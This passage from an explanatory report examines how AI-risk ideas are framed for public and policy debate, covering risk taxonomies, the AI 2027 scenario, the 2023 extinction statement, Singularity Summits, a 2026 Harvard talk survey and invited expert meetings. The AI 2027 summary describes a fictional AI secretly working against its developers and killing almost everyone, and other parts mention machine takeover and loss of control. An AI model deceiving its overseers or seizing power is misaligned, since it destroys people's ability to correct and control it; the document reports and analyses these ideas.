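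The repository does not record how likely or how serious a risk is. A single researcher coded each entry, discussing it with colleagues where necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way. In the published paper, subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 covers fraud, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses the two numbers, so two officials who cite "4.2" could be discussing different risks.

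### One wrongful arrest, classified three ways

In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, and he spent almost a week in jail. Face recognition software had matched him to a man in a shop's security footage, and a detective had used the match to get a warrant.

Under the Causal Taxonomy, the arrest was unintentional and happened after deployment, but its cause is harder to classify. A coder would choose "AI" if they blamed the false match and could choose "human" if they blamed the detective, since improper use of a system counts as a human cause in the AI Incident Database, a public archive that applies the taxonomy to reported failures.

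The case fits at least three categories in the Domain Taxonomy. The software performed badly (7.3), it may have performed worse on Black faces like Reid's (1.3, unequal performance across groups), and the detective trusted it too much (5.1, overreliance). Slattery's team assigned each risk to the single most relevant category even though the domains overlap. If a coder did the same here, choosing 7.3 would hint at better software as the remedy, while choosing 5.1 would hint at rules for the police.

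Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, ask instead what damage people suffered. They recognise nine types of harm:

- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

Reid's time in jail harmed his civil liberties, and he may also have suffered distress, a damaged reputation and legal costs. A coder can record each of these harms as actual or potential without deciding whether to blame the software or the detective, but the resulting record does not help prevent similar arrests.

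This taxonomy is meant for the general public as well as officials and companies. More than 25 volunteers developed it from an archive of over 1,500 incidents. They tested it in nine rounds in early 2024, making more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents and revising the definitions where they had disagreed. They had not yet tried it on anyone outside the group. They also deliberately restricted it to near-term and documented harms, so Omar could use it to explain his concerns but Ruth could not, because no archive of incidents can include human extinction.

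There is a little evidence on whether coders agree. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.56 on the incidents' risk level under the EU's AI Act and 0.31 on the severity of the harm, which is usually considered only "fair" agreement. Ten incidents are too few for firm conclusions, but the disagreement on severity matters because people need to judge severity when they set priorities.

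### Who uses the taxonomies

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* claims more than 360 citations, including in two editions of the International AI Safety Report, and 370,000 website users. Credo AI, which sells AI governance tools, based part of its system of controls on the repository. Researchers have also classified over 1,000 laws and other governance documents by the risks they address, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

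Professionals do use these schemes, though much of the evidence comes from the people who made them. It shows that people use the terms, and perhaps understand them to some extent, but not that they argue better as a result. The closest it comes to a claim about debate is a testimonial from Madhu Srikumar of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, who credits the repository with helping the policy community to have "more grounded discussions". Nobody seems to have compared those discussions with ones held without the repository.

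The field has not settled on one scheme either. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes three that the database applies side by side. One classifies harms for policymakers. Another relates a system's goals and methods to the technical causes of its failure, as *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains. This is reasonable in an archive, because a lawyer and an engineer want different information from the same case, but it also means that two people can cite the same database while using different categories.

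### Scenarios

A taxonomy can name a catastrophe without explaining how it would happen. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls the existing classification of such risks "fairly subjective" and adds causal pathways. One pathway starts with a model that can help make weapons, leads to the release of a biological agent, and ends in mass deaths. A scenario turns such a pathway into a story that non-specialists can follow.

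The best-known example from politics comes from South Africa. In 1991 and 1992, while the country was negotiating the end of apartheid, twenty-two people from political movements, trade unions, business and universities held a series of workshops at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town. The facilitator, Adam Kahane of Shell's scenario team, asked them to discuss what might happen rather than what they wanted to happen. In Kahane's account, one participant told an early story in which the Chinese army helped the liberation movements win power, but dropped it after the others asked how that would come about. The group eventually reduced about thirty stories to four.

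In "Ostrich", the white government avoids a real settlement. In "Lame Duck", a long transition leaves a government too weak to act. In "Icarus", a popular new government spends too freely, and the economy crashes. In "Flight of the Flamingos", South Africans rise slowly and together under cautious economic policies. The group published the stories in a newspaper supplement and a video, and presented them to political and business leaders. According to Kahane, President F. W. de Klerk protested that he was not an ostrich. Years later Tito Mboweni, a participant who had become governor of the central bank, assured people that the country was not Icarus.

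It is much less clear whether the scenarios changed policy. When Glennifer Gillespie later interviewed participants, Trevor Manuel, by then finance minister, told her that Mont Fleur had not led directly to the government's policy, although a fair amount of the policy could be traced back to it. His claim is modest and believable, but he took part in the exercise himself. The new government did adopt a strict budget policy in 1996, which the Icarus story might support, but the need to service its debts and reassure nervous investors may be enough to explain that choice. The political economist Patrick Bond saw such exercises as a way of drawing the liberation movement's leaders toward policies that suited business. He has a point, since only one of the four stories ended well.

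*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, tells one story with two endings. A fictional American company gradually automates its own AI research until its staff find evidence in late 2027 that their best system is working against them. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and regains control, leaving a small committee with enormous power. The writers drew on forecasts and about twenty-five tabletop exercises. They said they were not recommending the slower path, but a reader who has just seen racing lead to the deaths of almost everyone is unlikely to view the two choices neutrally.

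The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027". That November, several of its writers published a joint article with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. Both sides agreed that AI far more capable than today's would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that until then AI would behave much like one. They disagreed about whether it would arrive soon. This is very close to what a shared frame is supposed to achieve, though the participants were a few experts who already wanted to understand each other.

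The date in the title has caused problems. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2028 when the scenario came out, and the group has revised its forecasts since. A physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the forecasting model and objected that its assumed growth curve largely determined the dates, almost regardless of how capable today's systems were. If 2027 passes without the events the scenario describes, many people will think the whole story has been refuted, although its steps could still happen more slowly. Mont Fleur's organisers avoided this problem by telling several stories without assigning them probabilities.

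### One-sentence statements

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement that called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The center explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many of them shared that concern. A public list of signatures is well suited to this because everyone who reads it knows that others can read it too. The center deliberately left out policy. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that a long menu of possible interventions would have diluted the message. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had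 published an open letter demanding a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and much of the response had been about the pause. In October 2025 the institute released a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until certain conditions were met. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of the three companies did not.

Politicians with different policies could quote the 2023 sentence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech that September, where she also praised the EU's planned AI Act. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in an October speech, where he promised not to rush to regulate. The sentence gave them a common problem but did not change their disagreement about regulation.

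Pollsters also used the wording. In June 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities found that about six in ten American adults agreed with the statement. A YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found around 70% agreement that summer. Agreeing was easy, because respondents did not have to say what should receive less attention in return. When Rethink Priorities asked which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, only about 4% chose AI, and far more chose nuclear war. The statement does not specify how AI could cause extinction or how likely that is, so someone who agrees with it may have no particular danger in mind. Critics who worry more about discrimination or surveillance objected that the statement drew attention away from harms already under way.

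Judging from these cases, the forms that reach the most people are also the hardest to revise.

| Form | Precision | Reach among the public | Ease of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary or concept review | High for each term | Very low | Easy until a law adopts the term |
| List of technical problems | High, for specialists | Low | Moderate; researchers tend to publish a new list |
| Risk taxonomy | Moderate; coders differ on mixed cases | Low, mostly professionals | Easy to extend, harder to renumber |
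| Scenario | High about events, low about likelihood | Sometimes high | Hard once a name or date has caught on |
| One-sentence statement | Low | High | Very hard; people signed those exact words |

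## Public lectures, from the 2006 Singularity Summit to a 2026 talk at Harvard

A public lecture leaves more time than a one-sentence statement to explain its terms, and the audience can ask questions. The Singularity Summit, an early series of lectures on advanced AI, began at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and ran once a year until 2012. The non-profit that organized it, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In March 2026, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke at Harvard, and he and his host surveyed the audience before and after the talk.

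### Nine questions at Stanford

A month before the first summit, Eliezer Yudkowsky forwarded the organisers' press release to a mailing list (*Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006). The host was Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which prepares students for research on human and machine intelligence. The co-sponsors included the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, the investor Peter Thiel's firm Clarium Capital, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website and a student transhumanist club. Admission was free, and there were around 1,800 seats, according to an online calendar listing (michaelroyames, 2006).

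The press release gave a question for each of nine speakers.

| Speaker | Question |
|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Will superintelligence help to reduce existential risks, such as the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism? |
| Cory Doctorow, novelist | Will technology serve people or control them? |
| Eric Drexler, nanotechnology pioneer | Will tiny manufacturing systems help to build better ones, in a loop that speeds up change? |
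| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | How likely is it that a network of "superminds" will eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades? |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Will the Singularity arrive gradually or rapidly, and how will humans stay in control? |
| Max More, futurist | Will emotional and ethical intelligence keep up with growing cognitive ability? |
| Christine Peterson, nanotechnology pioneer | How can humanity and the biosphere come through the Singularity safely? |
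| Sebastian Thrun, roboticist | How does AI compare with human skills, judging by a recent race between driverless cars? |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | How can people shape the "intelligence explosion" for humanity's benefit? |

These questions formed a public list of problems ten years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but they suited people who believed in the Singularity better than those who doubted it. The questions for Kurzweil, Peterson and Yudkowsky presupposed that it was coming. Hofstadter's left room for someone who thought the idea improbable, and Thrun's concerned machines that already existed. The organisers asked nobody what governments should do, although Kurzweil's question about control came close.

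One audience member, who wrote the blog Science and Reason, was interested but unconvinced. The post *Is the singularity near?* (2006) reports that Thrun described his laboratory's driverless car and said little about the Singularity. The blogger could not yet see much "science" in the subject and thought Hofstadter's best point was that it needed much more rigorous discussion.

### What the organisers hoped to achieve

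The organisers wrote much about understanding and hardly anything about policy. Todd Davies, the associate director of the Symbolic Systems Program, said in the press release that some people worked to hasten the Singularity while others thought it unlikely or dangerous. He promised "a public discussion of these important questions about our future". The calendar entry, which seems to repeat the organisers' text, gives the purpose as "to further the understanding of a controversial idea". Tyler Emerson (2007), the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that only a small group of scientists knew the central issues, and that he had created the summit to widen the discussion.

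The institute wanted this discussion to lead to research. In April 2006, during an argument in the comments under Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Emerson wrote that the institute needed "knowledge, skills, contacts, awareness, legitimacy" to hire gifted people who could find out whether "Friendly AI" (AI that would reliably be good for humanity) was possible. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described the summits as "movement-building" that had produced supporters and a pool of potential researchers.

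The summits were therefore field-building events with a public audience. Nobody in these statements proposes settling the terms before debating laws, so it would be wrong to credit the organisers with that plan.

### The missing speaker

Three days before the Stanford summit, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that no speaker would advocate government regulation of intelligent machines. He thought that such meetings should teach the public about the choices it faced, and that leaving one out would weaken the event. He was not trying to persuade anyone that regulation was necessary.

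Hibbard reviewed the speakers' views on regulation. Bostrom had warned of existential threats from AI but had not, as far as Hibbard knew, called for regulating it. Kurzweil had written that a greater intelligence would always get round measures devised by a lesser one. Yudkowsky, Hibbard wrote, was as clear about his contempt for regulation as he was about the dangers. The environmental writer Bill McKibben spoke from Maine through a life-size 3D display. According to Hibbard, McKibben wanted a total ban on the new technologies, which Hibbard considered shameful and politically impossible.

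The organisers had not excluded policy entirely, since a ban is a policy. One speaker wanted a ban and at least two expected little from government rules on AI, but nobody represented the positions in between. In the invented legislature choosing between a pause, licences and no new rules, this would be like hearing from everyone except the supporters of licences.

Jeff Medina suggested that Hibbard submit questions to the summit instead, and Hibbard did so the same day. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), he asked whether the institute intended to build AI first and let it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how anyone but a government would enforce the institute's safe design. In *two questions for Ray Kurzweil* (2006), he asked, among other things, whether designers could avoid the problem of controlling AI by building it with no motive to escape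 control. These were good questions, but submitting written questions is a poor substitute for speaking, because the organisers can leave them out and the questioner can't respond to the answers.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued about regulation before. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) records an exchange in which Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. Hibbard answered that his case rested on how probable unsafe AI was without regulation. Yudkowsky had a point, since it is hard to debate "regulation" in general, but that was a reason to invite someone with a proposal.

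Hibbard's obvious candidate was James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Hughes (2006) replied under the same subject line that discussions of superintelligence had paid too little attention to regulation. He favoured moderate rules, partly because they would prevent calls for a complete ban.

Hughes did speak at the second summit, in San Francisco in September 2007, though it is unclear whether Hibbard's complaint had anything to do with that. He told the audience he wanted to build a bridge to mainstream public policy so that people like them could "come in from the cold" (Hughes, 2007, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*). He had just heard that some of them hated the subject.

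He suggested that anyone using an AI system as dangerous as a car should need a licence, and that perhaps only governments should own one as dangerous as a nuclear weapon. He pointed out that about forty countries already restricted trade in supercomputers and encryption software under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, and he urged his listeners to talk to the officials who ran such schemes. Ronald Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, objected that governments could themselves behave like psychopaths and that other people would build AI in secret, and concluded that everyone should hope the institute created friendly AI first.

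Hughes made a proposal and Bailey gave reasons against it. They were able to have this ordinary policy argument even though people at the summit did not agree on what the Singularity was.

Hibbard eventually had a fuller exchange with the institute. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, opened the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) with statements Hibbard had already told him he accepted. One was that artificial general intelligence posed existential and other serious risks but could also be the best thing that ever happened to humanity. Muehlhauser then asked what Hibbard thought of speeding up safety research and slowing down work on more capable systems. Starting from common ground in this way resembles what advocates of a shared frame recommend, but this was a written exchange between two people who knew the subject well.

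### One word, several meanings

A week after the Stanford summit, LaBlogga (2006), in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, compared it with a workshop on artificial general intelligence. The blogger complained that people in both fields, particularly the singularity, worked in isolation, "not sharing a common nomenclature". LaBlogga proposed remedies including regular workshops and an organisation for outreach and policy.

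The organisers' materials support the complaint. In their press release, the organisers defined the Singularity as the creation of superintelligence, but also quoted Kurzweil, who called it a period of extremely rapid technological change. The printed programme described it as an "event horizon" beyond which models of the future stop giving reliable answers. The San Francisco Chronicle's preview, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, combined the idea of a horizon nobody can see past with that of a machine that rapidly improves its own programming.

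Emerson's argument on Fight Aging! shows the trouble this confusion caused. A commenter, Kip Werking, had accused the institute of being obsessed with bringing about an event that it also feared. Emerson called this absurd. Werking then quoted the mission stated on the institute's website, which was to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity. Emerson admitted that some of the site was four or five years out of date and advised Werking to read "Friendly AI" wherever he saw "singularity".

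Emerson had in effect applied Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute, and part of the disagreement went away. Werking now understood that the institute was not confident of a good outcome. But he could still state an objection without using the troublesome word, by asking why people who expected disaster didn't work to delay it. Emerson thanked him for the discussion and did not pursue the question.

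In a talk at the 2007 summit, Yudkowsky tried to sort out the meanings of "singularity" by distinguishing three schools of thought. Bailey's report outlines the talk.

- The "event horizon" school follows the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about a future containing minds far greater than his own.
- The "accelerationist" school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, expects information technology to go on improving exponentially until people merge with it.
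- The "intelligence explosion" school follows the mathematician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so an intelligence that uses technology to improve itself could enter a feedback loop and become vastly more capable.

Yudkowsky concluded that the three schools "don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other". This distinction let listeners tell which school an objection affected. At the same summit, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out that world output and life expectancy had grown steadily without speeding up. Kurzweil replied that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that output figures overlook how much better products have become. Their dispute was about acceleration, so even if Norvig was right about the past century, a machine that could redesign itself might still set off Good's feedback loop. IEET's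 *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* objected instead to the event horizon, noting that physicists proposed black holes to fit a particular model of the universe, whereas no model has a gap that AI would fill.

Before speaking at the 2009 summit in New York, the economist Robin Hanson listed eight controversial claims that people associated with the word "singularity". The list appeared in *Singularity PR Dupes?*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The first four claims were that progress is accelerating across many technologies, that smarter-than-human machines are likely within a few decades, that they will cause rapid social change, and that nobody can foresee this change. The next two were that one machine or a small group will probably take over, and that its values, which may drift, will then determine everything. The last two were that everything therefore depends on giving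 such machines stable values, and that nobody should build them before knowing how to do this.

Hanson's own answers were mixed. He did not think economic or technological progress as a whole was accelerating much. He expected smarter-than-human machines in half a century to two centuries, most likely after people had learned to copy human brains in software. He agreed that social change would then be rapid, but thought social science could help people foresee it. He considered a takeover by a single machine extremely unlikely. Two people could both say they believed in the Singularity and share hardly any of these beliefs. The eighth claim is also a policy, so anyone who used "Singularity" to mean all of these claims had already taken a side on what developers should be allowed to do.

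Hanson also complained that the organisers advertised the world's leading "dialog" on the Singularity, but most of the distinguished speakers would give their usual talks. Only Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon, also of the institute, would address the controversial claims directly, and all three were in favour. Hanson suspected that the organisers wanted to borrow credibility from people who might not agree with them. Someone on the organisers' side replied in a comment on Overcoming Bias that they did mean "dialog", though more for a related workshop than for the summit. The commenter added that association with high-status people was necessary, but not sufficient, to make an issue mainstream.

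Most of Hanson's point about the lectures still holds after that reply, although he may have been too pessimistic about one of them. Chalmers spoke at the same summit on "Simulation and the singularity", and later wrote that the invitation had prompted him to think further about the subject. In 2010 he published a long paper that broke the argument for an intelligence explosion into premises. These were roughly that people will build AI as intelligent as humans; that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human (AI+); and that AI+ will lead to AI that exceeds the cleverest human by as much as the cleverest human exceeds a mouse (AI++). The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then published more than twenty replies.

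Critics could now say which step they rejected. This is the clearest improvement in debate that came out of the summits, but it required a paper and a journal, and it mostly benefited academics.

### How the series ended, and which terms lasted

The summit's price rose from $50 in 2007, which Emerson had charged to attract a large audience, to $500 in 2009, according to Hanson. Bailey counted about 600 people in 2007, and TechNewsWorld's *Technological Singularity* estimated 500 in San Jose in 2008. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) claimed about 1,000. These figures don't show how many attendees were newcomers. The New Atlantis (2009) found the New York talks too short and too technical for the audience to absorb, and suggested that the speakers might have assumed everyone knew the basics. Forbes (2009) reported that two hedge fund managers had flown in from London for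 the weekend, and that many computer scientists and engineers remained sceptical of the Singularity.

The summits also came to cover a wider range of subjects. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists 11 main talks from 2006, 5 of which have "Singularity" or "Singularities" in the title. Only 1 of the 16 sessions it lists for 2012, excluding the opening remarks, has either word in its title. That year, the psychologist Steven Pinker spoke on the history of violence and Linda Avey on personal genomics. Some of the summits' effects had little to do with shared terms. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Thiel became one of its first investors.

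In December 2012 Singularity University (2012), which ran courses on new technologies, announced that it had bought the summit and that the Singularity Institute was turning to research. According to the institute's newsletter, most of the proceeds would go into a fund for a Friendly AI team. The institute also agreed to change its name as part of the deal, and MIRI (2013) gave the reason as "brand confusion" between two organisations with "Singularity" in their names. Some commenters on Hanson's post had urged the institute to drop the word for a different reason, that it misled people.

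"Singularity" never became a working term in AI policy. "AI alignment" replaced "friendly AI", and mainly specialists still use "intelligence explosion". "Superintelligence", "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" became much more widely used. The first two appear in public statements signed by hundreds of prominent people, and the third appears in company strategies and government documents. All three have narrower meanings than "Singularity", which may have helped them spread.

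The summits did little to establish the terms "existential risk" and "superintelligence". Bostrom had defined existential risk in a 2002 paper, and the 2006 programme's definition of superintelligence closely follows one he had published in 1998. A few thousand people heard the terms at the summits, but many more probably came across them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* or in the news after the release of ChatGPT.

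### The Harvard talk

Nobody seems to have tested what audiences learned at the Singularity Summits, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives before-and-after figures for a similar lecture. Soares spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The book calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so Soares and Yudkowsky were already arguing for a policy well before the talk.

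Soares summarised the case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. Kestin asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

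About 180 people attended. They could fill in an anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares matched the before and after responses of 89 people. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages.

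The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, the smallest possible increase, because those are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time, and 6 chose a lower one. Mean confidence in the estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement with the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which the survey reused word for word, rose from 93% to 96%.

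The changes depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Before the talk, the estimates had no significant relation to familiarity. Afterwards, people less familiar with the subject tended to give higher estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments. That is possible, but only two of the ten self-described experts changed their estimates. Both lowered them, which would happen one time in four if each were equally likely to go up or down. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event,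 and an hour of new material may have led some people to rate their earlier knowledge lower.

The general rise is unlikely to be random movement between ranges, since 29 people went up and only 6 went down. Its cause is harder to tell because the survey had no control group. The rise could reflect Soares's arguments, the effect of spending an hour thinking about extinction, or a wish to please the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the possible social pressure but not the missing control group. A comparison with a similar audience that had heard a sceptic would have been particularly useful. If that audience had also become more confident but lowered its estimates, the obvious explanation would be that people tend to follow whichever capable speaker they have just heard.

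The audience was also unusual. People chose to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and half of those who returned both surveys had put the risk at around 50% or more before the talk. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% to a similar question that did not assume companies would proceed unimpeded. Organisers of deliberative polls try to avoid this problem by inviting a random sample. Soares also had an interest in the result he helped interpret, since he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. Nothing suggests that he misreported the answers, and the paper includes the wording of the questions and the number of people in each group, but a replication by someone with no stake in the argument would be useful.

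The survey measured belief rather than understanding, which is its main weakness as evidence of a shared frame of reference. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence among people who changed their estimates as a sign of greater clarity, but it could equally mean that the talk was persuasive. Confidence rose most, by 0.80 points, among those who had heard only a little about the subject, and nobody checked whether they could now explain what alignment meant. Kestin's question about language models would have made a good test. Attendees could have written down, before and after the talk, why training on human writing might make a system safer and how Soares would answer.

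## Invited meetings of researchers and policy people

Soares's audience at Harvard chose to come, whereas the organisers of an invited meeting select the participants and can bring together people who would never attend the same lecture. Organisers usually keep journalists out or limit what they may report, and many also ask participants to agree on a text before they leave.

Private meetings let people be candid. An engineer can admit that her company's safety tests don't work, and a campaigner can concede that an opponent has a point, without being quoted in the news. An agreed text also gives the participants common ground in Stalnaker's sense, since each of them knows that the others accepted it. Officials who did not attend get a short list of points signed by well-known people.

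The public sees only the result of these meetings and rarely learns which proposals failed, who objected, or what compromise produced a vague phrase. A frame that eighty people worked out over a weekend may be common ground only for them.

### The Chatham House Rule

Many of these meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which a London institute of international affairs devised in 1927. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. If an engineer said at such a meeting that her company's tests had stopped working, Ruth could repeat this to her budget committee, but she could not name the company.

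Organisers sometimes use "Chatham House Rules" to mean something other than the actual rule. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains the term as a promise that nobody's statements would be shared without permission. The actual rule would have let participants repeat those statements without names, but it would have barred the organisers from publishing their group photograph, which names almost everyone in it. People who agree to "Chatham House Rules" can therefore have different ideas of what they may repeat.

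Speaking off the record lets people talk more freely, but it leaves readers with less information for judging their claims. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, Eli Pariser describes a 2025 conference in Berkeley where some sessions were off the record. A "senior lab official" told participants that AI models now wrote 90% of the code at one leading company. Someone else called this "a bit of a canard", because AI companies have unusually well-specified programming jobs and know best how to adapt their models to them. To weigh these remarks, a reader would want to know whether the official worked for that company and whether the doubter worked for a rival.

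### Four meetings that produced a document

| | AAAI panel, 2008–09 | Puerto Rico, January 2015 | Asilomar, January 2017 | Singapore, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who came | 25 researchers, 19 of them at the final meeting | About 80 people, mostly AI researchers and executives | About 150 people, with more from policy and rights groups | More than 100 people from 11 countries, some from governments |
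| Preparation | Months of discussion by email and phone | A programme on four themes | A draft list of principles, revised after a survey | A consultation draft |
| Product | An interim report | An open letter and a list of research priorities | 23 principles | A list of research priorities with a glossary |
| What followed | A long-term study at Stanford | $7 million in research grants | Endorsement by California's legislature | A second meeting and a revised list in 2026 |

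### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In the published terms of reference, AAAI promised to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". One group considered the pace of progress and the loss of control, another nearer-term problems, and another law and ethics. Nineteen members, including Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken at the first Singularity Summit, then met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009.

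*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that most panel members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these ideas suggested telling the public how unlikely they were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Because the meeting was closed and the interim report gives few of those reasons, outsiders learned that most of the experts were not worried but could not check the argument.

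The panel did not dismiss the subject altogether. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of its possible forms, both of which Chalmers partly supplied in 2010. Others expected malicious software that would study its victims and then secretly act against them, although Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case yet. The panel also saw value in research on verifying what complex systems might do.

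Panel members presented their conclusions in July 2009 at IJCAI, an international AI conference. Ten days later the *New York Times* ran an article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists among the press coverage. Anyone who read only the headline would have understood roughly the opposite of what the panel concluded.

The panel's most lasting result was a programme at Stanford that would commission a new report every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) explains that he proposed it because many of the panel's topics were too large for one meeting. He lists eighteen possible topics, including loss of control of AI and the deaths that result when hospitals are slow to adopt useful AI. In 2009 the panel had mostly treated loss of control as a popular misconception. Horvitz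 still thought that delays in using AI would probably do more harm than the dangers some people feared, but he now asked how loss of control might happen and what research would make it less likely.

### Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, held its first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The scientific committee included Horvitz, Selman and all three founders of DeepMind. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on panels. Bill Hibbard, who had complained in 2006 that the Singularity Summit had no advocate of regulation, also attended.

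The organisers scheduled some questions separately. On the Sunday morning, speakers discussed whether and when people would build AI with human-level abilities. The organisers told them in the programme to leave the consequences, including whether such machines would have goals, until four o'clock. Legislation came on the last morning. The separation was not strict, since participants had already discussed what to do about jobs in a session on the first full day, but they did discuss what might happen before they turned to the law.

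The open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which hardly any researcher would oppose. The list of research priorities attached to it was more specific. It divided the technical work into four problems:

- verification, or whether a system meets its formal requirements
- validity, or whether a system that meets them still does something unwanted
- security against deliberate manipulation
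- control, or whether people can correct a system once it is running

Neither document required a view on when superintelligence would arrive, or whether it would.

### Did Puerto Rico change researchers' minds?

Ariel Conn (2015) claims in the institute's annual review, *2015*, that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, but that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. Both could be true even if the conference changed few minds, because the organisers had chosen the guests and the letter was easy to sign.

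The best evidence for the claim is funding. Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation at the end of the conference. The institute received nearly 300 applications and awarded $7 million to 37 teams, some of it from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Sebastian Farquhar estimated in 2017 that the whole field had spent less than $2 million in 2014. Musk had been warning about AI in public since the previous summer and might have paid for research anyway, but the list of priorities described what applicants could propose. The winners included Thomas Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, established professors who had sat on the sceptical AAAI panel.

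The evidence from publications is weaker. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had two authors who had been in Puerto Rico, though both were already interested in the subject. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, later estimated that safety made up only about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022. Few researchers had therefore begun to work on safety, even if most had begun to take it seriously.

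In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading conferences how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Nearly half wanted it to have a higher priority, and by 2023 the share was about 70%. These surveys cannot show what effect the January 2015 conference had, because nobody seems to have asked a comparable group the same question before it.

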